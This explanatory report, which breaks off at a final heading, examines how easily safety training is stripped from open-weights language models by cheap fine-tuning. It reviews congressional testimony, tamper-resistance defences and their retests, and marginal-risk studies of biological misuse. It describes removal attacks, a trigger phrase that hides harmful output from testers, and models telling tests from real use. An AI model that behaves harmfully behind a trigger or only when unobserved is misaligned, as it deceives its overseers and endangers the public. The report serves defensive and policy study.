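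*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reported that guardrails could also be removed easily from models newer than GPT-3.5. These were the open-weights model DeepSeek-R1 and three closed models that customers could fine-tune: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Keeping the weights private does not protect safety training if the company lets customers retrain the model, though the company can still inspect the training examples, change the service or close an account.

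### The cost of removal and the cost of training

Gade and colleagues' model allows a simple comparison. Meta used 368,640 hours of processor time for the first stage of training the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. The team assumed a rental price of $1.50 an hour:

368,640 hours × $1.50 = $552,960

"BadLlama: Cheaply Removing Safety Fine-Tuning from Llama 2-Chat 13B" reports removing the model's safety training for less than $200 in computing. Pretraining the 13B model took 368,640 GPU-hours, which would cost $552,960 at $1.50 per hour, more than 2,700 times as much as the removal. At the same hourly price, $200 buys about 133 GPU-hours.

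Both figures cover only computing costs. Meta also paid for staff, data and failed experiments, and the $200 does not include the researchers' time or their existing knowledge of training models. The comparison also does not show how much Meta spent on the safety training itself. Gade and colleagues cite more than 350 people and several months of work, but they do not estimate the cost.

By the same arithmetic, the computing for the whole Llama 2 family would have cost about $5 million. Bengio had told senators that training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars. That was too high for Meta's models, at least for computing, but he was right that training costs much more than tuning.

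For somebody planning to misuse a model, the ratio matters less than the $200, which a small criminal group or many individuals could afford. In 2023 skill was probably a bigger obstacle than money, since these results came from researchers who knew how to choose examples and check the outcome. But only one person needs the skill, because once that person publishes the altered weights, everyone else can download them for free.

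### What a refusal score measures

A refusal score does not show whether the answers that a model does give are correct, or whether they would help someone do harm.

Gade and colleagues, like Lermen and colleagues, counted many refusals by having software search for stock phrases, such as apologies. The software would count a confused or useless answer as compliance if it contained none of those phrases. A model can also avoid a request without refusing it, by answering a milder question. To catch such cases, Gade and colleagues had one evaluator rate the usefulness of each answer, and the altered model scored between "moderately helpful" and "very helpful". The team did not report testing whether the instructions in the answers worked.

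Yang and colleagues had two people rate the harmfulness of answers from one of their altered models. The raters judged 76% of the answers extremely harmful and another 18% very harmful. These ratings measure danger more closely than a count of refusals does, but they still depend on how an answer looks to a reader, so a confident recipe with a crucial mistake could score as highly as one that works.

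The choice of requests also affects the score. Gade and colleagues criticised the set of 520 requests written by other researchers because 24 were slight variations on how to build a bomb and none asked how to develop biological weapons. Qi and colleagues drew their 330 requests from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, which range from malware to political campaigning, so a model can break these rules many times without giving anyone a dangerous ability.

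A good score on a safety test can also be misleading. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had only 4.2% of its answers rated most harmful in the ordinary test. When they added a secret phrase to the same requests, the figure rose to 63.3%. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have concluded that the safeguards were largely intact.

On tests of general ability, the altered models performed about as well as before, so the retraining had not damaged their knowledge or reasoning. The tests gave no evidence that the models had gained new knowledge.

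*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, includes methods for stripping a model's safeguards, then separately measures the accuracy of its answers, how readily it complies with requests, and the quality of its writing. In tests on Meta's Llama 3 models, removing the safeguards exposed more dangerous capabilities in larger models, so the consequences of removal can grow even if its cost does not.

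In the 2024 revision of their paper, Lermen and colleagues similarly accepted that current models had limited potential for misuse, citing studies of biological danger. They based their argument on the models they expected later.

### Which claims had evidence behind them

Senators and witnesses cited no source for most of what they said about safeguards in mid-2023. The table below lists the evidence each speaker did cite and the date of the study that best matches the claim.

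| Claim | Speaker and form | Date | Evidence cited | Matching study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA would write a deceptive request for money that ChatGPT would refuse | Blumenthal and Hawley, letter | 6 June 2023 | **None** | No matching test among these studies |
| Tuning a released model is "very cheap" | Bengio, oral testimony | 25 July 2023 | **None** | Alpaca, March 2023 |
| People can get around a released model's guardrails (implied) | Amodei, oral testimony | 25 July 2023 | **None** | The four preprints, October 2023 |
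| A group made a version of Stable Diffusion for nonconsensual sexual images | Blumenthal, oral remarks | 25 July 2023 | **None** | None of the four preprints covers image generators |
| Safety training is "highly porous" | Russell, prepared statement | 25 July 2023 | Experiment with MIT students | The experiment he cited, June 2023 |
| Researchers redirected a drug-discovery system towards toxic compounds | Russell, prepared statement | 25 July 2023 | The researchers' own experiment | The experiment he cited, already public |

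Russell was the only one to cite experiments, and neither of them involved removing a language model's safety training.

In July, Bengio could have cited Alpaca, which had been public for four months, but Amodei had no comparable study to support his hint that people could get around a released model's guardrails. His hint was an informed guess at the time, though it turned out to be right.

Gade et al. and Lermen et al. both quoted Amodei's warning to the senators that AI might soon help people carry out biological attacks, to explain why removable safeguards mattered. Anyone who cites their preprints to Congress as evidence of biological danger is therefore partly repeating Amodei's own testimony. Their experiments support the claim that safeguards can be removed, but they are not evidence for or against his forecast.

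On 17 September 2024, the subcommittee heard from people who had worked inside AI companies. These witnesses could draw on the preprints, which had been public for more than ten months. A workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had also accepted Lermen and Rogers-Smith's paper for a talk.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later tests suggest that safety training remains easy to remove, although developers have had time to strengthen it since the 2023 experiments. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI tried a range of attacks on 21 popular open-weights models and could alter all of them to get past their protections, according to the university's announcement of 25 August 2026, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said that available defences did not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model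 would stay safe. His colleague Sirisha Rambhatla added that the weaknesses might not be unique to open models.

An article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, reaches the similar but more cautious conclusion that guardrails are "probably removable for all open-weight models".

Removing safety training now takes less skill, though the basic finding has changed little. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes software that automates the removal of refusals on ordinary consumer hardware. Orr co-founded Alice, which sells AI security services and so has a commercial interest in the problem. His team altered six models and sent each of them 110 dangerous requests, and the altered models complied with 96% to 100% of them. One model had refused every request before the alteration and complied with every one afterwards, so its strong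 initial safety training gave it no protection.

A Financial Times test brought the issue to a wider audience in May 2026. The reporters, working with Alice, said they had removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and that the altered model then discussed subjects the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 also answered requests about chemical attacks and credit card theft. Other newspapers reprinted the 25 May report, including The Irish Times under the title *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

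This is good evidence that a person without a research laboratory could make a recent model comply with requests it would otherwise decline. It is weaker evidence of how completely the refusals disappeared, because the report gave no refusal rates. The report also did not state whether anyone had checked that the answers were correct. Orr's figures come from a separate, earlier test, so they cannot replace the missing refusal rates.

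The report also cites the creator of the removal software, who said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. He was describing the success of his own project, and a download does not show what someone did with the model. Even so, the figures suggest that many people who want a model without refusals can now download one instead of altering a model themselves.

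Google told the Financial Times that the removal technique was "a known technical challenge facing all open models", and that it tested its models for safety before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assessed its models' capabilities before release and held back any that posed a "catastrophic" risk unless it could sufficiently reduce the danger. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta claimed that the models' refusals would survive an attempt to remove them.

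## What a developer can still control after release

When somebody finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer's options depend on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can monitor what customers ask and what the model answers. It can retrain the model or adjust the filters around it, and every customer then gets the changed version. It can close the account of anyone who breaks its rules. It can also withdraw the product from all customers, permanently or until it fixes the fault.

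### Monitoring, changing and revoking

In oral testimony at the July 2023 hearing, Amodei said that a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, alter the model and revoke a user's access. After an uncontrolled release, he said, the developer can do none of this and the model is "entirely out of your hands". He was answering a question from Blumenthal about open source, and presented this as something that all the experts accepted but the senators might not know.

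Amodei cited no study for this claim, but it follows from where the computing happens. Every request to a hosted model passes through the company's machines, whereas with a downloaded copy, the request and the answer can both stay on the user's own computer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) draws the same conclusion about safeguards outside the model, reasoning that a malicious user can work with the weights directly, so the developer cannot limit access or filter inputs and outputs. Amodei's company sold hosted access and stood to gain from the comparison, but NTIA, which sold no models, later agreed with him.

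Amodei was more cautious about how much this mattered in 2023. According to the transcript published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, he thought the risks of the open models released by then were "relatively limited" and saw room for small and medium-sized ones, but he worried about later releases.

In his opening remarks, he had also said that it was hard to detect all of a system's bad behaviours without first deploying it widely. This strengthens the argument, though he did not connect the two. If he is right, every developer will discover some faults only after release. A company that hosts its model can then fix it for everybody, whereas a company that has published the weights can only offer a fixed version and hope that people switch.

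Some of Russell's proposals would also work better for hosted models. He described an idea from the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, for an encrypted store of everything a model produces. A social media platform could check an uploaded text against the store to see whether it was machine-generated. This works only if whoever runs the model sends its output to the store, and someone using a downloaded copy to spread disinformation would have no reason to do that.

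### Why recall cannot reach downloaded copies

In his opening statement, Russell proposed that systems that break the rules "must be recalled from the market". His examples of rule-breaking ranged from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. The recall would be involuntary and last until the company could show that the system would never break the rule again. He repeated the proposal when Hawley asked each witness for one or two recommendations.

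Amodei supported a recall mechanism too. He preferred to catch dangers by testing models before release, but he expected some dangerous models to pass and said somebody would then need the power to recall or modify them. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general like Hawley, was less confident in recalls because he remembered many consumers ignoring them. He wanted a recall power with "teeth" and someone to enforce it.

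A company can recall a hosted model by switching off its servers, whatever its customers do. Published weights are harder to withdraw than the consumer goods Blumenthal had in mind. A carmaker usually has some record of who bought its cars, and most owners want working brakes. Nobody has to register a model downloaded from a torrent, each copy can be copied again, and a person who intends to misuse it will not voluntarily delete it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that once weights are available for public download, there is no way to roll back all the copies. Nobody at the hearing pointed out that this puts released models largely beyond the reach of Russell's proposal.

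A recall order would still require the developer to stop distributing the model, and businesses that obey the law would probably stop using it. Russell also argued that the threat of recall would lead companies to spend money on understanding how their products work, because a long recall could put them out of business. That incentive is probably weaker for a company that gives its model away, as Meta did with Llama 2, since it has no sales of the model to lose.

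Russell also suggested a mandatory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. A user who downloads a model controls the software around the weights and may be able to remove the switch.

One of his ideas could in principle reach downloaded copies. He suggested that computers should run a program only after verifying that it is safe. This would put the control in the hardware, and he thought a bad actor would need tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to develop an alternative. He was talking about dangerous AI in general, not released weights, and he named no existing system that works this way. His proposal would also require replacing or modifying a great many of the world's computers.

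### Stolen weights, customers and hosting sites

Open and closed models differ less sharply in practice than in Amodei's account. The important difference is whether the developer controls every copy, and a company can lose that control without publishing anything.

| Situation | Monitor use | Change the model | Revoke access | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts the model | Yes, but misuse can escape notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
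| Customers fine-tune it on the developer's service | Yes, but harmful training examples can escape notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody steals the weights | Not the stolen copy | Not the stolen copy | No | No |
| Developer publishes the weights | No | Only in later versions | No, though a licence may forbid some uses | Only where users and websites cooperate |

Amodei himself raised the possibility of theft, telling Hawley that finished models sit on servers and "in theory, could be stolen or released in an uncontrolled way", and that Anthropic had published a blog post on the subject that day. Theft may put the model in fewer hands than an open release would, but the thief could be a foreign government or a criminal group, and the developer may not know about the theft. The LLaMA leak falls between theft and publication, because Meta chose who received the weights and then lost control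 of where they went.

Customers can also misuse closed models, as the October 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. A developer can respond only to misuse that it notices, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) write in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that monitoring may be difficult even for a company that hosts its model.

How well this response works also depends on the kind of harm. In the sequence Amodei described, the company acts after somebody misuses the model. Closing a scammer's account after the first hundred emails prevents the next hundred thousand. If someone uses the model to help with a biological attack, one successful use may be enough, and revoking access afterwards achieves little. Hosting is therefore a strong safeguard against repeated, visible abuse but a weaker one against the rare catastrophe Amodei feared most, unless the company's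 filters block the request when it arrives.

Websites that distribute models have some power as well. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). If a site of that size removes a model, casual users can find it much harder to locate. But removal does not affect copies that people have already made, as Meta found with the LLaMA torrents.

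### Licences and later versions

A developer can also forbid harmful uses in the licence. The terms are most likely to bind identifiable users with a business to protect, such as the large companies that must ask Meta's permission to use Llama 2. They do little against anonymous users or those in countries where the developer cannot sue. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

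Later versions give the developer more influence. Five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were general-purpose models less than a year old, which suggests that many users switch to newer models quickly. A developer that strengthens the safeguards in its next model can therefore expect ordinary users to adopt them in time. It can also decide not to publish the next model. Neither step removes the models already released, so a model that could write convincing scam emails in 2023 can still write them.

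Because of these limits, developers have to do most of the work before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that open-weights models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand, and on documentation and warnings for people who build on the model. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found little public evidence that developers of open-weights models were thoroughly testing what those models could do with the safeguards removed.

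### Amodei's challenge to advocates of open release

Amodei had urged the senators to challenge advocates of open release to make a released model's guardrails harder to circumvent. Success would matter a great deal because a safeguard built into the weights is included in every copy, so the developer would not need to monitor users or recall the model.

Researchers have since tried two main approaches. One is to train a finished model so that later retraining fails to bring back the dangerous behaviour. The other is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

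### Training a model to resist tampering

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented a method they had developed called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They came from several universities and safety organisations, including the Center for AI Safety. They wrote that some people considered it intractable to make open-weight safeguards resist tampering, and that no earlier method had given substantial protection.

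TAR begins with a model to which the developer has already added an ordinary safeguard. The training program then makes a temporary copy and attacks it with a short burst of harmful fine-tuning. It measures how much dangerous ability the attacked copy has regained, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The team repeated this 750 times in its main experiments. In simplified form, the program looks for weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

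*a* × (danger after a simulated attack) + *b* × (loss of ordinary ability)

The program averages the first term over several attacks. The second term is needed because a developer could otherwise get perfect resistance by filling the model with random numbers, which would make it useless. The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability. The team gave resistance four times as much weight as ordinary ability for biology and cybersecurity, and three times as much for chemistry.

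The team tested the method on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks but do not ask for dangerous instructions. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a successful safeguard keeps the score close to that. The team ran up to 26 different attacks, most of them lasting 500 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

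| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Best rival method after attacks | General knowledge, unprotected and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

TAR kept most of its effect under attack, while the rival methods lost most of theirs. However, it lowered general knowledge scores by about 10.6 percentage points. The team reported that protection varied against some kinds of attack that differed from those used in training. They did not try to defend against jailbreaks, or against attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the cost of training a new model.

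These results concern what the model knows, but the argument in Congress was mostly about what a model refuses, and TAR did much less to protect refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary safety training. That is an improvement, but the model still complied too often for its guardrails to be useful.

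### How durable the protection was

Qi and his colleagues at Princeton and Google retested the published TAR model for biology. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, allowing some random variation between runs. The model scored about 25% before the attacks, and the best run of each attack raised its score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model.

The two teams' figures differ partly because of what they counted. Tamirisa and colleagues reported averages, and the original results fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed. But an attacker with the weights can try as often as he likes and keep the best result, so the average understates the danger. A safeguard that usually holds is useful when a failed attempt locks the attacker out, which cannot happen with a downloaded model.

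Qi and colleagues found the same weakness when they retested another defence, RepNoise, which is meant to scramble a model's internal handling of harmful requests. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Under two of the settings used in the retest, the protected model ended up about as harmful as an ordinary Llama 2-Chat in the worst of five runs.

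The retest also showed that TAR had damaged the model more than its developers' general knowledge score suggested, leaving it less useful and, for many kinds of request, less safe. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the protected model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its ordinary refusals also weakened, and the share of harmful requests it answered on one test rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

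Qi and colleagues thought such methods might still make attacks harder, and could stop well-meaning users from weakening a model by accident. Their main recommendation was that developers say exactly which attacks a safeguard can withstand. They compared this to the rating of safes, where one certificate means that a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The TAR team seems to have moved in that direction. Qi and colleagues describe the original paper as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a revised version, whose acknowledgements name several of them, claims only "hundreds".

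### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a developer keeps certain facts out of a model's training, the model cannot output them, and retraining it to be more compliant will not supply them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach on biology. The team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, which publishes open models. It included Stella Biderman, who had commented on the LLaMA leak two years earlier. Their work is the closest thing to a reply from the people Amodei wanted the senators to challenge.

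The team filtered the training data in two stages. A program first flagged the fewer than 10% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of words associated with dangerous biology. A small language model then classified each flagged document as either about the dangerous subjects or ordinary science. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The team also tried a stricter version that discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

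The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, one on unfiltered data and the rest on filtered data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities. They scored no better than chance on the harder of two tests of dangerous biological knowledge, in which a model could not compare the possible answers.

The filtering also resisted tampering much better than earlier methods. The team retrained the models on text about the filtered-out subjects for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models still performed much worse on those subjects than the unfiltered one. Attackers had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the main rival method.

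This is a real advance, but the attack was small compared with the original training. The team had trained each model on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. The result sets a minimum for the effort needed to restore the knowledge. It does not show what a longer attack by a government or a well-funded group would achieve.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, made supplied information harder to use. But every defence they tested failed when they combined retraining with supplied information. They noted that if a search tool could find the material, a person could use the tool directly, so the model might add little in such cases.

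The experiment has other limits. The models were small, and the team did not try to match the best models of that size. The tests measured factual knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack. The team went further and taught the models false biology, but this brought no clear benefit and often increased the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

Filtering also works poorly against many of the harms that senators raised in 2023. Dangerous virology is a fairly narrow subject that most users will never need. But writing a fraudulent plea for money or an abusive post takes only a general command of language, which no developer could filter out and still have a useful chatbot.

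### Newer tests in 2026

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) extended the retesting by Qi and colleagues from two defences to six, and concluded that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode under continued training. The paper stresses that the attacker alone decides how much training to do. A developer can report that a safeguard survived a certain number of training steps, but cannot stop an attacker from training for longer, whether the test ran for a few hundred steps, as with TAR, or for 10,000, as in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

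Two papers for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, question whether fine-tuning is the right test of a model's defences. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that attacks requiring fewer resources raised the success rate of harmful requests from under 10% to between 16% and 97% on models with defences designed to withstand fine-tuning. Given that range, some defences evidently remained partly effective. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* examines three models and argues that resistance to fine-tuning alone is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves may be able to bypass its safeguards without altering its weights.

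Nobody has met Amodei's challenge for refusals, and the University of Waterloo's tests support that conclusion. For narrow areas of dangerous knowledge, filtering the training data has made safeguards considerably harder to remove, though only in small experimental models. Developers have begun to adopt this method. O'Brien and colleagues list several that mention filtering harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot protect a model whose weights people already have.

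## Whether a model without safeguards adds danger

Refusals do not reliably survive retraining, so a determined person can get a version of an open-weights model that answers almost anything. How much danger this adds depends on what the person could do without the model, which refusal scores don't measure. Instructions add little danger if they are easy to find elsewhere or don't work.

### Marginal risk

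*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the debate its standard measure for this question, marginal risk, which is the danger that open models add beyond closed models and existing tools. Two of the paper's 25 authors, Kapoor and Narayanan, had questioned the predicted wave of misuse after the LLaMA leak. Others worked for organisations with a stake in open release, including Meta and Hugging Face.

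The team borrowed its method from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before deciding how much to worry about it. The method has six steps, and an analyst applies them to one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government agency would go about it differently.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without open models.
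3. List the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, given the existing threats and defences.
5. Ask how easily people could strengthen the defences against whatever the models add.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

The third step matters for fraudulent email, for example, because email services and operating systems filter suspicious messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. A model that writes convincing messages may therefore add less risk than its fluency suggests. When Blumenthal and Hawley complained that LLaMA would write a plea for money, they didn't ask how many more people a scammer could defraud with its help.

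The answer also depends on what the open model is compared with. An open model might give people no information that they couldn't find online, yet still be more dangerous than a closed model whose safeguards block the same information. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards also fail. The comparison should be with a closed model as it works in practice, including the misuse its developer fails to notice.

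The team used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies could not, on their own, show that open models had increased the danger to society, though they were not necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples. In February 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, and the team knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Anyone applying their judgement to later models has to check both assumptions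 again. They reached a very different conclusion about their other example, sexual images of people who had not consented to them.

The framework has limits, several of which its creators acknowledged. It does not weigh risks against the benefits of open release, and it cannot assess dangers nobody has thought of. A lack of evidence may also reflect a lack of research. Özcan and colleagues argued in 2025 that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far was not evidence of safety, because models were improving quickly.

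Comparing each new model with the open models already available has another problem. Each release may look like a small step, even if ten such steps add up to a large increase in danger. A fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in a particular year, avoids this, but it can make one developer's release look responsible for danger that other developers have already created.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It also argues that one comparison at the time of release is not enough. Users may fine-tune the model afterwards, and better reasoning makes misuse more practical when safeguards fail. Testing before release has also become harder because leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

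### The dispute over anthrax

Congress's best-known argument about marginal risk took place in private on 13 September 2023, at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which criticizes social media companies, said that Llama 2 had given his team instructions for a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg disputed that this mattered.

The forum was a closed-door gathering rather than a hearing, as Jalonick and O'Brien reported in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours behind closed doors* (2023). Zuckerberg published his prepared opening remarks in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), so they do not record his reply to Harris.

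Still, the claim reached many more senators than the July testimony did. Five senators attended the July hearing, while Schumer said more than two-thirds of the Senate came to the forum.

Two press accounts differ on what Harris said. A Washington Post story, reprinted by the Press Herald, attributes its account of the exchange to two people familiar with the meeting. The other relies on two senators who were present and a third person familiar with the forum.

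| | Washington Post story | Account from two senators and a third person |
|---|---|---|
| What Harris's team did | Stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 | Took Llama 2 for a "test drive" and prompted it |
| Reported cost | $800 and a few hours of work | None given |
| What the model described | An unnamed biological weapon | Anthrax |
| Zuckerberg's reply | Anyone can find that information on the internet | Anyone looking for a guide could find one on YouTube |
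| Harris's response | None reported | YouTube does not offer such guides, and Llama 2's detail was unique to a powerful model |

The accounts may describe the same test, since Harris's engineers could have altered the model before prompting it. Whether they altered it matters, because prompting alone would be a jailbreak, which also works on closed models, whereas the particular concern about open release is retraining.

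The $800 figure is evidence of retraining, because a few prompts would not cost that much. It is also believable, since two research teams soon did the same for less than $200.

Harris's account of what the model then wrote is harder to assess. Neither press account mentions a published study or an expert check of the instructions. Harris also discussed the meeting in a podcast episode, the Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), but the episode's page doesn't list a study either. The Senate AI Working Group later linked to participants' written statements in its policy roadmap, but a statement alone would not show that the instructions worked.

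Two people familiar with Meta said that any sufficiently large model could be expected to give such an answer unless its developer restricted it. This supports Harris's claim that Llama 2 would produce instructions of some kind, but it doesn't show whether those instructions would be accurate.

Amodei's testimony gives a reason to doubt that Llama 2's instructions were complete. He had told senators in July that the AI tools of the time could supply only some of the missing steps in making biological weapons, and did so "incompletely and unreliably". His company was testing some of the most capable models then available, and Llama 2 was less capable than the leading closed ones. If the better models could not give reliable guidance, Llama 2 probably could not either. An exception would be a weapon for which good instructions were already common online, but then Zuckerberg's objection would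 have more force.

But Zuckerberg's reply, as reported, was too simple, because finding some information about a weapon online is different from finding everything needed to make it. Amodei had testified that certain steps required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks. Even if all the pieces were public, a model might help by collecting them, explaining them and answering follow-up questions. Harris made this kind of claim when he pointed to the level of detail.

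Both men were therefore making claims about marginal risk. A researcher could test these claims by giving one group internet access and another group internet access plus the altered model, then having specialists compare the results. Neither man reportedly offered such a comparison, and the format made it hard for senators to demand one. Elizabeth Warren complained that individual senators could not ask questions during the morning session. One senator said the exchange had caught people's attention, but the meeting then moved on to the next speaker.

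### What Amodei conceded and what he predicted

At the July hearing, Amodei called the risks of the open models released by then "relatively limited". His forecast concerned later systems, and he did not claim that Llama 2 was a serious biological threat.

Amodei based the forecast on Anthropic's six-month study of biological misuse, done with biosecurity specialists. According to the transcript published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, he said that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that AI could fill in all the missing steps, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He added that Anthropic had briefed government officials, all of whom found the results disquieting.

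Amodei's prediction became stronger as the hearing went on. In his opening statement, he said there was a "substantial risk" of this happening. Later, answering Blumenthal, he referred to biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Blumenthal had said earlier, before any of the witnesses spoke, that some of them put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. A reader who sees only one of these passages could misjudge how confident Amodei was.

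Amodei's evidence was difficult for outsiders to evaluate because he described Anthropic's study to the senators only in general terms. A straight extrapolation also assumes that progress will continue at the same rate and that no other obstacle will become the limiting one. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and colleagues noted that access to information might not be the main barrier to a biological attack, and that measures at later stages might do more to prevent one.

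He did tell the senators that measurement was critical because, without a way to tell whether a model was dangerous, any system of regulation would be a "rubber stamp". Two to three years from the hearing is July 2025 to July 2026. Since the hearing, researchers have produced some of the measurements he wanted.

### Experiments on biological misuse

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reports the first prominent experiment on an altered Llama 2 and biological weapons. The researchers asked 17 participants to find out how to obtain and release a virus that had caused a past influenza pandemic. The participants openly stated harmful intentions and put their questions to two versions of the largest Llama 2 model: the ordinary version with its safeguards, and a "Spicy" version fine-tuned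 to stop refusing.

The ordinary version usually refused, but the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain the virus. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well developers had safeguarded those models.

The experiment showed that removing refusals changed what people could get from Llama 2. But no control group used only the internet, so the experiment could not show that the altered model gave people more than a search engine would have, the comparison on which Harris and Zuckerberg disagreed. Kapoor and colleagues made this objection and noted that accurate information about such pathogens was already public. They judged that the study left out four of the six steps, including the existing risk and the evidence of marginal risk.

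The experiment did not measure how much Llama 2 added, so it gives no way to predict how much future models would add. This is a problem even if, as Gopal and colleagues could reply, their conclusion concerned future models. The experiment also tested only whether people could collect information, not whether they could use it in a laboratory.

Other researchers did include internet-only groups. Mouton and colleagues (2024), at RAND, had teams plan hypothetical biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Patwardhan and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, compared students and biology experts who used only the internet with others who also had GPT-4. According to Kapoor and colleagues, neither experiment showed that language models significantly increased access to the information needed for an attack. Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier,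 so they support Amodei's view of the danger at the time but cannot refute his forecast.

#### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weights model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out what someone could achieve by altering the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes this work.

The researchers went further than the teams that had stripped the refusals from Llama 2. They trained the model to comply and also tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and rewarded the model for doing well on them while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises. The method addresses a weakness in ordinary safety tests, which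 are run on a model as its developer releases it and so don't measure what a determined attacker might turn it into.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weights models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could already do. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

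OpenAI was judging its own product, and the tests measured performance on tasks, not success in a laboratory. Its two comparisons also use different baselines. OpenAI defines the High level in biology partly by how much a model helps novices beyond the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline. The comparison with other open models uses a baseline that rises with every release, so gpt-oss added little by that standard partly because other developers had already published capable models.

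#### A trial in the laboratory

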